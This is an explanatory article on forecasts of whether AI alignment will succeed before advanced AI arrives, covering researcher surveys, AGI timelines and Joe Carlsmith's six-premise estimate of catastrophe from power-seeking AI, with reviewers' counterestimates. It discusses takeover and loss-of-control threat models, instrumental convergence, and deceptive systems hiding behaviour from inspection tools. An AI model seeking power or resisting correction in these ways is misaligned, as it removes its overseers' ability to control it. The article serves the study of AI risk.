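# How likely technical AI alignment is to succeed in time: the numerical estimates and what they measure

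## What it means for alignment to succeed in time

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Researchers worry that people may build systems they cannot check or correct, and that such a system, with the wrong aims, could do permanent damage. Surveyors, forecasters, funders and career advisers have tried to estimate the probability that alignment work succeeds before that happens. Their estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of an AI disaster ranging from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that people who give such estimates do not all have the same disaster in mind.

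### The basic terms

Alignment is one part of the control problem, the wider task of keeping advanced AI safe by any technical means. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Other methods limit what it can do, for instance by monitoring it, cutting its access to networks or keeping a reliable way to shut it down. A system with bad aims is under control but not aligned if it has no chance to act on them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers often blur alignment and control. People could also lose control in ways that have little to do with misalignment. According to that paper, enough disruption would cause humans to lose control even if AI did not gain it.

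The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It does not specify whether those are the developer's, the user's or society's, so an AI general that faithfully carries out a dictator's invasion is aligned with the dictator.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work people do, though the exact threshold varies widely between sources. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), uses the word for AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible.

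In an AI takeover, AI systems replace people in controlling what happens to the world. Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated plot. Many systems with different aims could push people aside while competing with one another, much as humans came to dominate other animals without any one human group planning it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. It overlaps with AI takeover, but not completely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even if people can never regain control, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. An obedient AI could also help a human user cause an existential catastrophe without an AI takeover.

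### Solving the problem and merely not failing

Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem has four conditions. First, there must be no loss of control, which he defines as AI systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended becoming the dominant actors on the planet. Second, people must have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and much faster science. Third, someone must have built superintelligent agents. Fourth, people must be able to get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities safely.

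Only a loss of control counts as failure, so solving the alignment problem is one of several ways to avoid failure.

| Outcome in Carlsmith's scheme | Loss of control | Superintelligent agents exist | People can safely use their main capabilities | Main benefits within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | Yes | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| Avoiding | No | No | Does not arise | Perhaps, by other means |
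| Handling | No | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks | Perhaps, by other means |
| Solving | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Carlsmith wrote, the world was avoiding the problem because nobody had built a superintelligent agent. People could choose not to build one, or they could get many of the same benefits from narrower systems. Carlsmith calls an outcome that is safe but gives up the main benefits "costly non-failure", and would accept it if necessary.

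His definition is also weaker than it sounds. It does not require control to last forever, or even for the next few decades. One developer could meet all four conditions while somebody else's rogue system is already at large, or while a careless competitor races ahead. Solving alignment in this sense is therefore not enough to guarantee safety, nor is it necessary to avoid disaster.

The definition also leaves a system's motives open. It requires that people can use the system's abilities safely, whether because the system wants the right things or because it has few opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith acknowledges that this departs from common usage. A researcher who reserves "aligned" for systems that want the right things could expect the same future and report a lower chance of success.

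Some critics doubt that "solved" is the right word. *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the hope for a solution to expecting one paper to deliver permanent marital bliss. That is a fair objection to anyone who expects a single proof to settle the matter. It applies less to Carlsmith, who requires only a state that people could reach and later lose. A forecast still needs a rule for deciding whether people have reached that state.

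### Three quantities under one name

People who ask how likely alignment is to succeed may want any of three numbers. The chance of success is the probability that alignment is good enough by the time it is needed, given all the work that will be done. The risk is the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Marginal tractability is how much a specified increase in funding or staff would change either probability.

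The risk of catastrophe isn't simply one minus the chance that alignment succeeds, because alignment can fail without causing a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 60% chance of failing and that a third of failures lead to catastrophe. The chance of success is then 40%, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%. Subtracting that risk from one would put the chance of success at 80%, twice the correct figure, while subtracting the chance of success from one would put the risk at 60%, three times the correct figure.

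The missing 40% covers futures in which alignment fails without causing a catastrophe. People might notice the failure early and contain it, stop building more capable systems, or lose control of a system too weak to do permanent harm. The size of this share depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. For example, a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important would count toward an estimate of existential catastrophe but not an estimate of extinction.

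The 20% figure is accurate only if success removes the danger. Under Carlsmith's definition, it does not necessarily do so, because another developer could still lose control of its AI. Any probability of that would have to be added to the 20%.

The 40% already counts everyone who will work on the problem, including people nobody has hired yet, so neither it nor the 20% can be used to work out what another hundred researchers would achieve. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of success lowers the risk by only a third of a point. Extra work can also lower the risk without making alignment more likely to succeed. If better plans for containing rogue systems cut the share of failures that end in catastrophe from a third to a quarter, the risk would fall to 15% with the chance of success still at 40%. In the introduction to his series of essays, Carlsmith makes a claim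 about the value of extra work without giving a number. He thinks the amount and quality of AI labour put into safety work is one of the things people can most usefully change.

Much of the public argument uses an even looser quantity, P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces such figures as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but it quotes a broader estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He gives a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which combines failures of the model itself with harm done by people, organisations and nation states. The part due to misalignment must be smaller than the total, but he does not say how much smaller,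 so his figure cannot be converted into a chance that alignment succeeds.

### Averages and conditions

A group's estimate can depend on whether it is reported as a median (the middle answer when all the answers are ranked) or a mean (the sum of the answers divided by how many there are). A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

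The mean and median summarize the same answers. At least half of the researchers put the probability at 5% or lower, but a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to more than three times the median. When most answers are close to zero, outliers can pull the mean up much further than down, because nobody can answer below zero. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean also reflects how high the most worried respondents' estimates were. The question did not mention alignment or set a date.

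Unlike an unconditional estimate, a conditional one assumes that something else has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains both. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did, and the median answer to this conditional question was 2050.

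The experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 are conditional, although a heading in the institute's own write-up omits the "if". They put the chance of the condition being met at 80%, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Interpolating between the panel's dates puts unconditional even odds roughly in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from two separate questions need not multiply neatly, but removing the condition does move the date of even odds later.

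The same mistake can distort estimates of risk. If the hypothetical 20% assumed that AGI arrives this century, and the chance of that is 80%, the unconditional risk is 16%. A low unconditional figure may therefore reflect confidence in alignment or doubt that anyone will build AGI.

### When the deadline falls

Alignment succeeds in time if it is good enough when the first system arrives whose failure people could not undo. That makes the deadline a level of capability, and the date has to come from a forecast. Assuming that such a system arrives at some point, the chance of success is a weighted sum over the years in which it might:

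P(success) = sum over years *t* of P(arrival in *t*) × P(alignment is good enough by *t*, given arrival in *t*)

Two people who agree completely about how hard alignment is, and therefore about the second factor for every year, could still report very different chances of success because they expect the system to arrive at different times.

Forecasters expect AGI at very different times. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,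 is at the early end. In November 2026, it put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their deadline for alignment is earlier than that. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They argue that people will be in an extremely bad position if such a system is misaligned and its owner uses it to improve AI. They also think companies are not on track to align it.

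These dates can change quickly. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for a narrower milestone, AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The main cause of the shift was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain measurement, and the forecasters, who published in a hurry, had not worked out why their earlier model missed the acceleration.

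Recent progress is still evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This doesn't prove that AGI is a year away, because AI may progress faster on benchmarks and in mathematics than on ordinary work.

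Older estimates often have such a deadline built in. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assessed the likelihood of the relevant kind of AI by 2070. If it comes decades sooner, researchers will have less time to prepare, and the chance of success should fall unless something else makes up for the lost time. AI itself might make up for it by doing alignment research. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and another in which it makes people better at handling AI safely. A year in which AI does most of the safety research could produce as much progress as many earlier years, if people can trust the work.

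## Surveys of AI safety researchers from 2021 to 2026

The main surveys of AI safety researchers have mostly asked about catastrophe, and none asked for the chance that alignment will succeed. Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey came closest. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are unusually pessimistic about alignment. AE Studio, a software and AI research company, asked whether alignment research was on track, but it recorded degrees of agreement, not probabilities.

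### Bensinger's 2021 survey

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" (the research question). He then asked the same about "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (the misalignment question). He posted both questions, with his notes to respondents, in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* so that readers could guess the results before he published them.

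In his notes on the research question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the actual future with that of a world identical except for an enormous technical effort, such as ten thousand top researchers, emulated on computers, working for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. The answer is therefore the probability that the future goes badly and that vastly more research would have prevented it, not the probability that alignment fails. Suppose a respondent thinks misalignment has a 50% chance of ruining the future, and that in three fifths of those cases no amount of research would have helped. Leaving aside other dangers from AI, she should answer 50% to the misalignment question and 20% to the research question, where 20 percentage points is the most that extra technical research could reduce the risk.

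Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed it on to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. About 117 people received it, and 44 (38%) replied. The 117 is approximate, partly because one contact posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members were in the survey's target group. No respondent listed DeepMind as an employer.

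The median answers were 20% to the research question and 30% to the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One person answered 1.9% and 2%, and another answered 98% and 96%. The person with the very low answers also put the chance of people achieving AGI at about 94%, so doubt about AGI does not explain the low answers.

Neither median can be turned into the chance that alignment succeeds. The remaining 70% on the misalignment question includes futures in which alignment fails but people contain the failure, and futures in which people never build AGI.

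In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign more than a 10% probability to a permanent and drastic loss resulting from the field's failure to solve some technical problem. He considered the research question reasonably close to that claim. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy work, 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. They included 10 of the 15 technical safety researchers (67%) and one of the four others. The technical researchers were more worried, as one might expect, but four people are too few to establish a difference. Bensinger thought that views had probably shifted since 2017 and that he should have hedged his prediction more.

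Answers differed more by employer. The five respondents who named MIRI gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question, while those at OpenAI gave a mean of about 21%. Excluding the five MIRI respondents would lower the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%, so they do not account for the high overall result.

Many respondents gave a much higher answer to the misalignment question than to the research question, and several explained the gap in comments that are in some ways more useful than the averages. One, who answered 20% on research and 90% on misalignment, thought that enough technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, worried that researchers might find a solution and the company building the AI might apply it badly or ignore it. They also thought that alignment might always reduce capability, so that developers who used it would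 fall behind competitors, or that the problem might have no solution. Alignment succeeds in time only if developers both have a solution and use it, and an estimate of research progress alone would not cover whether they use it.

The comments also show that the answers depended on how people read the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the misalignment question, then said it would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. The wider reading included futures where people never develop sufficiently advanced AI. A reader of Bensinger's earlier post wrote that the clarifying note completely changed the answer they would give to the research question.

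### A second survey, with lower answers

At about the same time, another group asked 75 people who worked on AI safety and governance for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including catastrophes from people misusing it. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Both were lower than in Bensinger's survey, although they should have been higher because his question covered only misalignment.

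Several explanations were proposed for the difference between the two surveys' results, but nobody established how much any of them mattered. The second survey invited more small organisations and more people who mainly worked on something other than AGI. Only one of its 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, against five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. It also offered a fixed list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, and Bensinger suspected that such a list makes low answers look normal. His own respondents may have known that he put a high probability on AI risk, and some may have followed the online argument that led him to run the survey.

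The second survey also asked about a world in which AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people associated with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalist community. For that scenario, the median estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. Going by the means, respondents thought these communities' future work would reduce the risk by nine percentage points. This estimate covers a whole movement's contribution, including its work on governance, and many respondents belonged to that movement. It is still one of the few survey results on how such work affects the risk.

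### Whether research is on track

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The most common response was "somewhat disagree" to the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. Respondents also generally disagreed that existing research covers the plausible approaches well.

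This is the only result among the surveys here that concerns success before a deadline, but it doesn't directly measure the chance of success. Someone who answered "somewhat disagree" could put that chance at 10% or at 45%. The statement also covers only current research, whereas the chance of success depends on future work too. A researcher who expects the field to grow tenfold, or expects AI to take over much of the work, could reject the statement and still be fairly confident that alignment will succeed.

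In spring 2024, most respondents did not expect AGI before 2029, and they thought the field was behind even with that much time. If AGI comes sooner, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the same research would be further behind. But respondents were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve alignment than about testing models for dangerous behaviour or working out how they function internally. If AI does end up doing most alignment research, the 2024 answers would have left out much of the relevant work.

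AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents to its *Survey for alignment researchers* through an open call on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people worried about AI. It invited anyone in the field to fill in a short anonymous form and offered to donate $40 to safety organisations for each eligible reply. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR took part, and 18% of the sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of newcomers who read LessWrong, and it is hard to know whether more experienced researchers would have been more pessimistic.

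Berg and colleagues conclude that the field should pursue neglected approaches, which is also what their company does. The result is equally consistent with other responses to research that is behind schedule, such as pausing or slowing AI development, which about two thirds of the respondents seemed to support.

CaML, a group that studies alignment and the treatment of non-human minds, put a newer poll, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, to 15 alignment researchers and then to the public. It covers narrower disputes, such as whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their internal workings. One reader complained that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. The same complaint could be made about a statement like "on track to solve alignment".

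### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invited meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave estimates of 70% or above.

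The 25% covers catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the question does not mention AI. One attendee thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others were probably thinking about AI, given who they were, but the 25% is only an upper limit on the probability they would give to a catastrophe from misalignment before 2100.

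Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. These two could expect the same future and still give different answers.

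The organisers then asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could choose up to three of 14. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations made up the top tier.

This could reflect a loss of faith in alignment research, confidence that the research is going well, or a judgement that technical work already gets a large enough share of the money. The memos that attendees wrote for the meeting support more than one of these readings. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten human survival if the models were more capable.

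Attendees also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into addressing the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and people who expected it later leaned towards fewer by a wider margin. The organisers found the overall result surprising, but a critic in the comments did not, and pointed out that the question could be read as being about growing the total budget or dividing a fixed one. Respondents who assumed a fixed budget would have had to rate some areas lower in order to rate others higher.

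The same critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that the organisers had picked attendees partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group was selected, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect. He said that attendees had themselves voted the popular memos up the list, and that many had probably filled in the survey before reading any, though he did not have full data on that.

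Another commenter questioned instead whether the summit represented schools of thought outside its mainstream, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people around Anthropic. He thought it fair to judge the summit by whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each school, and he expected it to do neither very well nor very badly. He also thought each school had only a few real thought leaders, so averaging the views of a whole conference would dilute the opinions that matter. An attendee reckoned that about half of the schools he listed were decently represented. These objections weaken the ranking of sub-fields, where the memos favoured one side, more than the spread of risk estimates, which is already about as wide as it could be.

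### Machine-learning researchers on how hard alignment is

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed a much larger group of researchers, most of whom do not work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

Some respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would carry out a request literally even if nobody wanted the result. A majority said this problem was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. A majority also thought it was very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

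These answers are about difficulty, so they bear on the chance of success more directly than any estimate of extinction risk does. But they include no deadline, and respondents may have misjudged the difficulty of the problems they compared alignment with. In the same survey, they estimated that AI was about 27 years away from solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about three years after the survey. Alignment might also be easier than they thought. If their ranking was right, however, fast progress on the easier problems is bad news, because it leaves less time to solve the hardest one.

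Grace and colleagues also asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the 912 people who answered, 20% thought this more likely than not, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning between 10% and 40%. Knowing those reasons would help people check whether a system is aligned, but alignment could succeed without that knowledge or fail despite it, so these answers don't estimate the chance that alignment succeeds.

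The best-known results come from a question about extinction, which had three versions. Each respondent saw one. The version about future AI advances in general had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a version restricted to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%. The third version, which is the closest to the risk from misalignment, asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. It had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together, and the answers to this version should have been the lowest, or close to it. Different people answered each version, but the smallest group had more than 600 respondents, so the higher answers are more likely due to the wording, which seems to make the outcome easier to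 imagine by naming a cause.

Wording can affect other groups' answers far more. Grace and colleagues cite research from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave the low estimates.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news reports presented the median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the questions also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, lead researcher Katja Grace says one weakness is that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, though she thinks there is some evidence that the share is low.

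AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In March 2026, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold who had created the question *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) was still waiting for the results.

### Who is in the samples

The way people came to answer differs as much between these surveys as the questions do.

| Survey | How people came to answer | Replies | Result | What it measures |
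|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, research question | Direct invitation or through employers | 44 of about 117 | Median 20% | Harm that vastly more technical research would prevent |
| Bensinger, misalignment question | Same | Same | Median 30% | Catastrophe from misalignment |
| AE Studio | Open call on a forum | About 125 | Mostly "somewhat disagree" | Whether current research will succeed before AGI |
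| Summit | Attendance at an invited meeting | 59 who agreed to publication | Median 25% | Catastrophe from any cause before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, difficulty | Email to every author with a known address | Part of 2,778 | 57% harder or much harder | Difficulty relative to other AI problems |
| AI Impacts, control version | Same | 661 | Median 10% | Catastrophe from losing control of AI |

AI Impacts did far more than the other surveys to limit self-selection. It wrote individually to published authors, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents $50. It received replies from 15% of 18,459 working addresses. Non-response could still bias the results, because people who fear AI might be more willing to answer.

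AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this criticism. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed worriers cannot be the cause of that figure. There were smaller distortions, some of which lowered the overall estimates. For example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates of risk but were less likely to reply. None of this rules out some unmeasured difference between the 15% who replied and the 85% who didn't, but a critic would have to say what that difference is.

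Surveys of safety researchers sample a self-selected group, because people often enter the field believing that the risk is high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, in which case safety researchers' higher estimates deserve extra weight. Or worried people may be more likely to study it, in which case the estimates mostly reflect who chose to enter the field. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

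Self-selection can accompany very large differences in estimates, even among people with no special knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a talk about AI risk at Harvard University, attendees gave a median of around 50% on a question adapted from one on which AI researchers had given 5%. The question had changed a little and more than two years had passed, so self-selection is not the whole explanation. But these people had chosen to attend the talk, and their median was twice that of the summit's attendees.

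So selection probably raises estimates of catastrophe, but it could raise or lower estimates of the chance that alignment succeeds, because people may leave the field out of either confidence or despair. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. A survey of current alignment researchers would miss both him and those who left because they thought the problem was hopeless.

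## Joe Carlsmith's multi-step estimate and its reviewers

Surveys rarely record the reasoning behind people's conclusions. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021). He split one path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to acquire power and to stop people from correcting it.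 Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
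| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage of more than about $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises. He did not want readers to put much weight on the figure. His most optimistic and most pessimistic values for the premises gave products from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

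In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six probabilities unchanged. Expecting APS systems sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because the product of the six would be only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

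### The premise about alignment

Carlsmith's 40% probability for the third premise is the closest his report comes to estimating how likely alignment is to be hard. The remaining 60% is not his estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds.

The premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with the difficulty of building an unsafe one that people would still want to deploy. If alignment is extremely hard, but testing exposes unsafe systems and nobody wants to deploy them, the premise is false even though nobody has solved alignment. The standard for a safe system is also modest. It must not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it encounters, and developers can achieve that by limiting its abilities, monitoring it closely, or giving it the right aims.

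The 40% is the chance that the premise is true, not the chance of failure. Even if the premise is true, Carlsmith sees a 35% chance that people avoid failures on the scale of a trillion dollars. Once people can afford to build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, his figures imply a 26% chance of such failures (0.40 × 0.65) and just under a 10% chance of existential catastrophe.

He was unsure about both halves of the comparison. He expected full alignment to be very difficult because developers select AI systems for their behavior without directly choosing or understanding the systems' objectives, but he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to deter companies from risky systems, and ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system was hiding them. Still, a system could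 be so profitable that its developers overrated their ability to control it, or competition could push them to deploy it knowing the danger.

The 40% also allows for about fifty years of research, much longer than the shortest recent AGI forecasts leave.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of them, including two that Carlsmith added later. The last column below shows the result of Carlsmith's calculation with each reviewer's probability for the third premise and Carlsmith's own for the other five.

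| Reviewer | Third premise | Reviewer's own total by 2070 | Carlsmith's total with that third premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% | 0.01% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% | 8.3% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% | 9.0% |
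| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% | 9.6% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% | 9.6% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% | 10.3% |
| Nate Soares | 90% | Over 77% | 11.6% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | No answer | Under 0.001% | – |

As a group, the reviewers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the difficulty of alignment but somewhat more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe. Of the eleven who estimated the third premise, seven gave it a higher probability than he did, but seven of the twelve reviewers reached a lower total probability of catastrophe.

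Garfinkel and Soares differ sixfold on the third premise. Replacing Carlsmith's probability for that premise with theirs changes his overall estimate to 1.9% with Garfinkel's figure and 11.6% with Soares's. When each reviewer multiplies all six of his own probabilities, Garfinkel gets 0.4% and Soares gets 69%, about 170 times as much, so most of the gap comes from the other premises. The anonymous engineer thought alignment was very likely to be hard but still arrived at 2%. The engineer expected smaller accidents to alert people in time, and so gave only a 10% chance that trillion-dollar failures would follow.

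Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted Carlsmith's 40% but reached a total one tenth of Carlsmith's. He explained in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that most of his 40% covers systems that are only subtly misaligned, such as an AI that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects the opera. He also expected rival AIs, armies and governments to keep a dangerous system in check, as armies and governments do with dangerous countries. Carlsmith replied that competition among misaligned systems protects people only if people can still compete with them. He pointed out that competition among humans doesn't make chimpanzees more powerful.

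Aschenbrenner also asked how much of the risk came from problems that a few more decades of technical work could solve, and how much was bad luck that nobody could prevent. Carlsmith agreed that the question was important but said it was outside his project. So neither his 5% nor the reviewers' totals measure how far additional work would reduce the risk.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), Soares, then the head of MIRI, argued that the third premise could hold even if alignment were not extraordinarily difficult, as long as it took longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one. Carlsmith expected years of work with APS systems before that point, during which researchers would learn from real failures and get help from weaker AI. They also disagreed about whether people would respond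 to a serious accident. Soares pointed to the world's failure to prepare for the next pandemic after Covid-19, while Carlsmith thought the backlash after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island was relevant too.

Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all. If so, they would learn to build one and to align it at about the same time. Lifland wanted Carlsmith to ask what it would take to reach safety rather than how people might avoid catastrophe. He thought the emphasis on catastrophe made it easy to overlook how many developers would have to be careful.

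Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His estimate for the third premise accounts for a factor of 400, and his 0.5% for permanent disempowerment accounts for another factor of 80. He is still sceptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. If he is right, Carlsmith's case for the third premise is much weaker, but refuting the arguments for a premise falls far short of showing that it has a 99.9% chance of being false.

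### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

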